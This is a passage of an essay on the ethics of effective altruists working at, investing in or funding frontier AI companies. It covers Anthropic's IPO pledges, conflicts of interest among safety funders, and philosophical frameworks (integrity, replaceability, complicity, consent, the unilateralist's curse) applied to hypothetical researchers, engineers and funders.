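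Carlsmith accepted that the conflict was real and said he would take the shares for now. He wanted money to give away, but he also mentioned security, his family and the freedom to fund his own projects. He said he would keep thinking about it and would give up the shares if he later decided he should. He also pointed out that if only safety staff had to refuse shares, and the company did not make up the difference in cash, safety jobs would pay much less than capabilities jobs, and talented people who care about both money and safety would choose capabilities jobs. Paying safety staff an equal amount in cash would avoid this, but it would not reduce the conflict for executives, who have the most shares and influence.

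Coxon told Axios in *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before any of his equity vested, so he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. Kokotajlo also put money at risk to speak. Their examples show that owning or expecting shares doesn't stop everyone from leaving or speaking out, but nobody knows how many people had the same doubts and waited for their next vesting date.

### Investing in AI to pay for safety

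Tallinn accepts this conflict of interest as a matter of policy, holding AI shares and spending the proceeds on safety. Suppose a donor has $10 million to invest. Bonds will grow to $15 million whether AI advances quickly or stalls. Shares in an AI company will be worth $100 million if AI advances quickly and $2 million if it stalls. If the two outcomes are equally likely, the shares are worth $51 million on average. They also pay out if AI advances quickly, which is when safety work needs the money. If AI stalls, the donor has less to give, but there are fewer safety problems to fix.

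Even if such investments do nothing to speed up AI, a weakness of the policy is that much of the profit may arrive late, because private shares can be hard to sell for years. A grant in 2021 could have trained a researcher who would by now be training others, while a much larger grant in 2027 may have only months to do any good.

A donor who owns AI shares also loses money if governments halt AI. This doesn't seem to have stopped Tallinn from supporting a pause. In March 2023 he signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, which he had helped found, asking every company to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. He was already rich, though, and a charity that depends on one such donor is less free to take that position than the donor is.

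Moskovitz and Tuna, who also invested early in Anthropic, moved their stake in 2025 into a nonprofit they have not named, to avoid profiting personally, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. This answers the charge of greed, but whoever runs the nonprofit still has more to give away if Anthropic does well.

### The Anthropic fortune

Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026 at a price that valued it at $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their equity. The promised shares were worth $112 billion at that price, so each founder would give away $16 billion and keep $4 billion on average. Dagens PS' *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*, a Swedish report on the sale, points out that the promises are voluntary and that the founders can withdraw them.

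Some employees have made more binding commitments. One wrote under Carlsmith's essay that they had legally pledged half their equity to charity. Anthropic encourages such gifts by matching them. According to that employee, the company adds three dollars for every dollar that relatively early staff donate, on up to half of their equity, and one dollar for every dollar that later staff donate, on up to a quarter. An early employee with $10 million in shares could therefore donate $5 million, and charity would receive $20 million including the match.

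The company also plans to put 5 percent of its shares into a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. The table compares the main estimates of what all this could be worth.

| Amount | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $37.8 billion | The founders' pledges at Anthropic's valuation in February 2026 | Transformer |
| $112 billion | The founders' pledges at the November offer price | KSL |
| $75 billion | The 5 percent fund at the same price | Calculated from KSL |
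| $156 billion | Commitments by Anthropic and its employees | TechCrunch, cited by Dagens PS |
| At least $37 billion a year | Intended giving made possible by the leading American AI companies | Nan Ransohoff, cited by KSL |

The founders' pledges and the fund already come to $187 billion at the offer price, so the $156 billion estimate must use a lower price or leave something out. Most of this money has not yet been given away, and its value changes daily. Anthropic's shares fell below the offer price within a week, but Fortune reported that by 4 December they were about 45 percent above it. At that price, the founders' pledges would be worth about $162 billion.

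Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until the spring, so they will still own them in January, when Anthropic is due to decide whether its security is good enough to start training its next model.

A promise to donate also changes the conflict of interest without removing it. If the share price halves, an average founder loses $2 billion personally and the causes they support lose $8 billion. An employee who would never endanger the world for personal wealth might risk it to fund malaria nets or safety research. Effective altruists may be more tempted than other people because they take the good that money can do so seriously.

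It's not clear how much of the fortune will go to causes connected with effective altruism. The Financial Times, cited by Dagens PS, found that more than 60 current and former employees had pledged at least a tenth of their income through Giving What We Can, a number equal to only about 1 percent of the company's staff of 5,300. But the founders hold far more than most employees, and the people at the company who have taken the Giving What We Can pledge include Dario Amodei, his co-founder Jack Clark and Amanda Askell. If a twentieth of the founders' pledges went to AI safety over ten years, it would supply $560 million a year, compared with the $336 million in total that Coefficient has directed to alignment-focused research.

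### Whether the recipients can judge the company

Coefficient is tied to Anthropic through Karnofsky's job and marriage and through Moskovitz's early investment. It is the largest funder of 80,000 Hours, which advises people on whether to work at Anthropic, and the main funder of Transformer, which reports on the company. Most of the people and organisations involved have disclosed their ties, which helps readers discount what they say but doesn't make their opinions independent.

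The problem is worst for organisations that check Anthropic's safety claims. Its scaling policy calls for outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company. Karnofsky, who led the policy's revision, acknowledged that many employees are part of the AI safety community and "could be a major source of donations" to the nonprofits best qualified to do the reviews. A reviewer could own no shares and still know that a harsh report would upset its donors.

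One user of the movement's forum predicted that donors from the industry will be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them" and will favour charities that suit their interests. Transformer wrote that it is reasonable to suspect that MIRI and PauseAI, which want to stop companies like Anthropic, will get little of the money. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her organisation because the refusal serves Anthropic's interests. The refusal may serve those interests even if Coefficient had another reason for it, such as doubt that protests work. But Coefficient will find it hard to convince her of that, given its ties to Anthropic.

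Hostile outsiders worry more about concentration of power. Pirate Wires' *Misanthropic Altruism* (2026) warns that well over $100 billion could make a few grantmakers aligned with effective altruism very powerful very quickly. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, has said he doesn't expect Coefficient to play an overwhelmingly dominant role. Other advisers are competing for the same donors, and thousands of employees deciding for themselves where to give would be less able to punish a critic than one billionaire.

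The community also has recent experience of relying on a single fortune. When FTX collapsed, charities lost grants they had expected and some had to return money. Jeff Kaufman argues that Anthropic employees earned their shares legitimately, so nobody would claw back their coming donations in the same way, even if the share price crashed. He is probably right, but relying on these donations could still affect a charity's judgement.

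The best answer to the critics is how people with these ties have behaved so far. 80,000 Hours published Wiblin's appeal to Anthropic's staff to oppose the company's own bill about two weeks before the share sale, when everyone in the movement knew the money was coming. Some of Anthropic's fiercest opponents still come from the same community. But outsiders can't see the criticisms that people softened or never wrote.

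An organisation that wants outsiders to trust its judgment of Anthropic could refuse donations from the company's founders and staff, or limit them to a small part of its budget and publish the figure. Either choice would be expensive, because Anthropic's employees may soon be the field's largest source of funds, and the organisation would have to compete for researchers with groups that had accepted their money.

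## Whether it is right to contribute to a harm in order to reduce it

In *Against Utilitarianism* (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a chemist whose choice resembles that of people who fear AI and could work for the companies building it. George has just finished his doctorate and can't find a job. His health is poor, his wife has to work, and the strain is hurting their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George says he opposes chemical warfare. The older chemist isn't keen on it either, but points out that the laboratory will carry on regardless. If George refuses, the job will go to another young chemist who has no such scruples and will probably push the research harder.

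Utilitarianism is the view that people should do whatever produces the most well-being. A utilitarian would normally tell George to accept the job, since his family would be better off and the research would go more slowly. Williams objected that utilitarianism reaches this answer too easily. As Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021) explains, he thought utilitarians hold people responsible for too much, including what others do, when each of us is specially responsible for our own actions. George has built part of his life around opposing these weapons. If he has to drop that commitment whenever other people's plans make it inconvenient, his actions no longer express who he is. Williams called this a loss of integrity, meaning the unity between a person's deepest commitments and their actions.

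Integrity is a reason to refuse, but not an absolute one. In Williams's other example, a traveller called Jim meets an army captain who is about to shoot 20 villagers. The captain will free 19 of them if Jim shoots one. Williams thought Jim should probably do it, but nobody should find the decision easy.

A utilitarian could defend George's refusal by counting further effects of taking the job, such as the guilt he would feel or the example he would set. Williams rejected both arguments. If taking the job is right by utilitarian standards, he argued, the guilt is irrational and a consistent utilitarian should give it little weight, and George is too obscure for his example to matter. That is not true of the best-known people who join AI companies. When Karnofsky or Carlsmith goes to Anthropic, many people who respect them hear about it, and some of those people are choosing jobs themselves.

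George's case differs from theirs in other ways. He could benefit the world at the laboratory only by working less zealously than his rival would. An AI engineer who planned to do that would have to deceive colleagues and might soon lose the job, while a safety researcher would be doing different work altogether. George also needs the money, whereas most people a frontier AI company wants to hire have other good offers. And many effective altruists don't oppose AI the way George opposes chemical weapons, because they want it built, but later and more safely. Someone who thinks, as Carlsmith does, that nobody should be building superintelligence yet is closer to George's position.

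### MacAskill's argument from replaceability

In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, MacAskill (2013) argued that an altruist can often do more good in a lucrative but controversial industry than in a harmless one, by giving away much of the pay. His example is Sophie, who could become an engineer at a petrochemical company. If she refuses, someone else will take the job and the company will emit just as much carbon dioxide. If she accepts, her concern about emissions might lead her to reduce them a little, and her donations will help the poor. Nobody ends up worse off than if she had refused. MacAskill thinks the people most threatened by climate change would ask her to take the job if they knew all this.

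He contrasts this with a surgeon who kills one patient and uses the organs to save five others. The patient who is killed would otherwise have lived, so the killing leaves that patient worse off. Sophie is more like Jim, whose victim would have died anyway.

In real jobs, two people would rarely do exactly the same harm. A trader who speculates on wheat will make different trades from whoever would otherwise have had the job, so different poor people will suffer. MacAskill thinks taking the job can still be right if the trader doesn't intend the harm and does much more good than harm. He compares it to bombing a munitions factory to end a war early, knowing that some civilians will die. But he does not think it would be right to kill 100 civilians to save 101. He also refuses to defend careers such as contract killing or drug dealing, however much the person would donate.

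MacAskill relies on two historical cases. Oskar Schindler ran munitions factories for the Nazis, deliberately ran them badly, and used the profits to save 1,200 Jews. Friedrich Engels did a job he hated at a capitalist firm to support Karl Marx. Anyone who thinks it is always wrong to work for an immoral organisation has to explain why people admire Schindler. Engels's case challenges the view that such work always destroys integrity. MacAskill grants that Williams may be right about George, but says that many young people have no deep commitment against a particular industry, and that others have one only because they assume that everybody who works there adds to the harm.

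One objection is that replacements are rarely equivalent. 80,000 Hours had already retreated from the replaceability argument in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), which noted that someone who suits a job well is probably hard to replace. If Martin is a better pretraining engineer than the next candidate, he speeds up AI more than that candidate would, so the people at risk would not ask him to take the job.

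Another objection is that a harmful act can be wrong even if somebody else would have done it. *An ethical defense of safer supply*, an article about providing drugs to addicts, gives the example of Red, who sells Pat a gun that Pat uses to commit murder. The article draws on an account of complicity under which Red is complicit even if Pat could have bought a gun elsewhere. 80,000 Hours takes a similar view of AI jobs. It thinks there is a strong common-sense case against doing work you believe would be harmful overall, even if it would get done anyway.

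MacAskill could answer that Red did no good to offset the murder, while Schindler, who also provided supplies to killers, did a great deal. That reply is fair, but it limits the argument, because replaceability can reduce the harm a person has to compensate for but can't provide the compensating good.

MacAskill also accepts that people may burn out, fail to get the high-paying job, or pick up their colleagues' values and keep the money. He suggests that they announce their plans publicly or even sign a legal deed to give. These precautions work for donors like Sophie but would help less at an AI company, where an employee could keep every pledge and still come to believe, without good reason, that the danger was exaggerated.

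### Degrees of complicity

Many people make a moral distinction between doing harm and enabling it. Someone who poisons a well does harm, and a shopkeeper who knowingly supplies the poison enables it. Most people would blame both, but they would blame the poisoner more.

Chiara Lepora, who has worked for the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin divide such involvement more finely in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). In a 2017 summary with the same title, they define complicity as a secondary contribution to a wrong that someone else commits. On their view, people who carry out a wrong together, such as bank robbers and their getaway driver, are more than complicit, because each bears full responsibility for it.

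*Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* applies the distinction to technology. A researcher who improves a face recognition algorithm contributes to whatever harm others later do with it. Consultants who install a tracking system for an oppressive government are joint wrongdoers, because they adopt the government's plan and help carry it out. If training a dangerous model is wrong, Martin is more like the consultants, and a safety researcher whose method happens to help other developers is more like the face recognition researcher.

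A person is complicit only if they contribute willingly to a wrong and know, or are at fault for not knowing, that they are contributing and that it is wrong. *Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce* explains that, on this theory, they need not share the wrongdoer's aims. This is awkward for effective altruists, because an engineer who puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent and goes to work anyway lacks the excuse that a colleague who sincerely thinks extinction is a fantasy may have.

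Lepora and Goodin express the blame for complicity as a formula:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Responsibility depends on how freely and knowingly the person acts. A bank clerk who opens the vault at gunpoint has none, so both terms of the formula are zero. Contribution depends on how central the act was, how close it was to the harm and whether the person could reverse it, among other things. If each factor runs from 0 to 1, two fully responsible employees who each contribute 0.25 to a wrong with a badness of 0.8 both score 0.2 for their contribution. A reluctant employee who shares none of the company's purpose stays at 0.2, while an enthusiastic one who half shares it gets another 0.5, for a total of 0.7. The formula helps separate the considerations, but it should not be taken as a measurement. It gives a lot of weight to attitude,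 even though both employees did as much to endanger everyone.

Under the theory, people whom others could replace can also contribute to a harm. An assassin's backup is "potentially essential", because the murder could have happened in some ways that required the backup. Similarly, an investor whom others would have replaced still contributed, though less than someone whose money was indispensable.

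Being complicit is sometimes right. An aid agency may be able to feed starving people only if it lets a warlord take some of its food. Lepora and Goodin think this may be the lesser evil, but that the agency should admit it is helping the warlord and not claim that its good intentions make it innocent. Safety researchers who work at a company they consider reckless could likewise say that they are helping the company and that this may be the lesser evil, and some at Anthropic have come close to saying so.

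The charge of complicity assumes that the companies are doing something wrong. If building frontier AI is a reasonable risk, helping them doesn't make anyone complicit. But many people who defend helping the companies can't make this argument, because they agree that no private company should be allowed to take such a risk with everyone's lives.

### Risking the lives of people who have not agreed

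Everyone imposes some risk on strangers. Drivers do it whenever they pass a pedestrian, and most people accept this because the risk is small, the law limits it, and nearly everybody benefits from the roads. The risk from AI is much larger, and the people who bear it have had little say in whether to accept it.

On the earlier figures, Martin's two years in pretraining make powerful AI arrive about six hours sooner. If each lost year adds one percentage point to the risk of extinction, he adds about seven in a million to every living person's risk of death, roughly the risk of a single parachute jump. But parachutists choose to take that risk, while Martin imposes it on 8 billion people, for an expected loss of more than 50,000 lives.

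A safety researcher such as Ruth also speeds AI up slightly, but may reduce the danger by much more. If so, everyone she puts at risk is safer overall because of her, and none of them has an obvious reason to object. MacAskill imagines people giving Sophie this kind of agreement. But it is not real consent, and a surgeon may not operate on an unwilling patient merely because the operation would help. Somebody who thinks Ruth's research is useless also would not agree that she had made them safer.

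Nobody can ask 8 billion people individually, so the nearest substitute is a public decision. A 2025 statement called for a ban on superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and strong public support for building it. When a reader asked Carlsmith why he had not signed it, he said he supported the right kind of ban but was not sure how much public support a safe technology should need beyond ordinary democratic approval. That is a hard question for governments, but it does little to defend the companies, which began building with neither strong public support nor democratic approval.

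### The thresholds for harmful jobs

80,000 Hours' *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job* advises against careers that directly cause serious harm, even for people who expect to do more good overall. It argues that such jobs may violate people's rights and can damage a person's character and the reputation of any movement they belong to. People who think the benefits are unusually large are probably overestimating them, especially if they stand to gain money or status. There is often a harmless job that is nearly as good.

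The article also appeals to moral uncertainty. In a survey of 931 philosophers, 24 percent accepted or leaned towards consequentialism, the view that only results matter. Since the others may be right, 80,000 Hours thinks even a convinced consequentialist should hesitate to break ordinary moral rules. It rules out fraud to fund charity, covering up misconduct by people who do important work, and violent protest, even to prevent an AI disaster.

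But every career does some harm, so the article suggests thresholds for when good can outweigh it:

- If the benefits are smaller than the harms, including hidden ones, don't take the job.
- If the benefits are very confidently 100 times larger, they probably outweigh the moral objections. People who care mostly about results might accept 10 times, and people who care more about rules might require 1,000.
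- If the benefits are between one and 100 times larger, ask whether the harm is a means to the good, whether the people harmed have not consented, and whether the arrangement is exploitative or unjust. If any answer is yes, it is probably best to refuse.

When the harm is only a side effect, the article suggests that benefits two to five times larger may be enough. It describes all these figures as a rough impression of what philosophers think. The figures also depend on knowing how large the harms and benefits are, which nobody knows for AI.

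On the earlier invented figures, Ruth adds two researcher-years of safety work. If her research speeds up AI a tenth as much as Martin's work does, the field loses 0.2 researcher-years, so her benefits are ten times her harms. That is well short of 100, but the acceleration is a side effect, since her research would be just as useful if it didn't speed up AI at all. The remaining difficulty is that nobody has consented to the risk, so under a strict reading of the test, Ruth should refuse. That seems too strict when the same people bear the risk and get the protection.

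Martin's two years in pretraining took two researcher-years from the field. He would have to add two researcher-years of safety work to cancel that harm, four to do twice as much good as harm, and 200 to reach the 100 to one ratio. Each added researcher-year would take him two years on the job, because the same figures are based on the assumption that half of what he does would have happened anyway.

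Carlsmith reaches a similar distinction through different reasoning. He thinks a new employee normally strengthens whatever the institution is already doing, so the good done by a person's own work at a harmful company has to outweigh this effect. He thinks people should check that case by case and allow for their biases. His view that such jobs can also be morally permissible rests on an intuition about safety researchers he knew at Anthropic, including Hubinger. Intuitions about friends and respected colleagues are not very strong evidence, though most of the other approaches support his view here.

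### Choosing for everyone in the same position

Some critics of the community apply to AI companies the usual argument against littering, which is that people should act as they would want everyone in their position to act.

Suppose a company has 200 jobs in pretraining and 300 qualified applicants, half of whom fear AI. If one of the fearful applicants refuses a job, somebody else takes it. If all 150 refuse, only 150 applicants remain and 50 jobs stay empty, an average of one for every three refusals. An applicant who considers only their own choice would therefore miss the large effect of a policy that the whole group followed.

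Tallinn accepts that this criticism of his investments has force, and refers to functional decision theory, which says that people should choose as though they were deciding for everyone who reasons the same way. But even if everyone who reasons as he does had refused to invest, it would probably have changed little in his case, since ordinary investors were available.

Wei Dai declined to invest in Anthropic, and Tallinn cited this as an example of the theory at work. But Dai replied that he did not endorse using the theory here. He suspects that human decisions are barely linked in the way it requires, because people differ in their ethics, their attitude to risk and their trust in others. The only decisions linked to a person's in this way might be those of their copies in other possible universes. He relies on common sense and standard game theory instead. He declined because he did not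 want to signal approval of Anthropic, become biased in its favour, or take part personally in something he thought increased the danger. The last reason is close to George's.

Dai may well be right about the theory, but people can influence one another without it. Effective altruists read the same forums, and a well-known investor who publicly refuses can persuade others to refuse. The policy argument then becomes an ordinary prediction about how many people will follow.

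Carlsmith considers whether the same reasoning would require Anthropic to shut down because that is the policy it would want every company to follow. Like Karnofsky, he thinks not, because some developers say they will carry on whatever anyone else does. They would not follow the policy, so Anthropic can't choose it for them. He says some theories might tell people to follow the policy that such developers would choose if they were wiser, but he finds this less natural.

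His reply defends a company better than it defends an employee, because determined racers can keep a race going without that company but can't necessarily fill every post that worried engineers leave empty. For safety researchers, the policy argument favours taking the job, since if they all refused, their work would be left to people who care less about it, or not done at all.

### The unilateralist's curse

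Well-meaning people can also do harm by acting on their own judgement when many others could do the same thing. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) considers a group of altruists, any one of whom could launch a project that would affect everyone. If each follows their own judgement, the project will go ahead more often than it should, because one overly optimistic person is enough to launch it.

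Suppose that starting an AI company would do more harm than good, and that each person able to start one has a 10 percent chance of wrongly concluding the opposite. If there is one such person, the chance that someone starts the company is 10 percent. If there are ten, judging independently, the chance is 65 percent, and the person who starts it may be as careful and honest as the rest.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, compares the curse to an auction, where the bidder who values the item most wins, and so often pays too much. A sensible bidder allows for this by bidding less. Someone planning to found or fund an AI company should similarly ask why others who share their fears have not already done so.

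In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), the same three philosophers recommend a principle that would discourage people from acting alone. A group could vote, discuss the decision first, or defer to what most members think. Tallinn consulted Yudkowsky and Soares before he invested. Open Philanthropy consulted its technical advisers before its grant to OpenAI, but two of them worked there, so they were unlikely to correct for too much optimism about the company.

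*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that the philosophers who proposed the principle concede that history does not clearly support it. It is also hard to say who belongs to the group. If people worried about AI had deferred to most AI researchers in 2010, they would have stopped warning about it, because most researchers thought AGI was disreputable. They might never have helped DeepMind if they had deferred only to one another. The curse is a good reason to seek out people who disagree, but it doesn't provide a way to decide whose disagreement should count.

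### A funder, a safety researcher and an engineer

The table applies these approaches to Ruth, Martin and a funder who is considering a large unrestricted grant to an AI company, like the one Open Philanthropy made in 2017.

| Approach | The funder | Ruth, the safety researcher | Martin, the pretraining engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Refuse if the company's main work violates the funder's deepest commitments | Usually no conflict | Refuse if he thinks nobody should do this work yet |
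| Replaceability | Give if others would have paid and the grant buys something valuable | Accept | Accept only if he is no better than the next candidate and does enough good elsewhere |
| Complicity | Enables the company, more seriously if the money is essential | Slightly complicit, but often the lesser evil | Close to a joint wrongdoer if the work is wrong |
| Consent | Must expect to make everyone safer | Easiest to justify to the people at risk | Hardest to justify to them |
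| Thresholds | Must reduce the danger at least two to five times as much as the grant adds | Passes if the acceleration is a small side effect | Fails without many years of later safety work |
| Policies | Refuse if enough other funders would do the same | Accept | Refuse if enough other engineers would do the same |
| Unilateralist's curse | A serious warning, since one funder can act for everyone | Little concern unless she publishes something dangerous | Little concern, since he can't build the model alone |

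Nearly all the approaches allow Ruth to take her job, provided that her research is useful and speeds AI up only a little. MIRI would dispute this, but mainly because it doubts that such research can succeed in time. Most of the approaches don't allow Martin to take his. His best defence is MacAskill's, which works only if he is easy to replace and does a lot of good with what the job gives him. No approach excuses him merely because somebody else would take the post.

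The funder is the hard case because the verdict depends so heavily on facts. If the grant brings powerful AI a month closer and each lost year adds one percentage point of risk, the funder must expect to reduce the risk by at least 0.17 to 0.4 points to meet the lower threshold, and by more than eight points to meet the higher one. A board seat might conceivably achieve the smaller reduction, but it is very hard to believe that it could achieve the larger one.

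A grant restricted to safety research, which OpenAI first asked about, would have been much easier to defend. It would have made Open Philanthropy's position more like Ruth's, although OpenAI could still have moved some of its own money from safety to capabilities.
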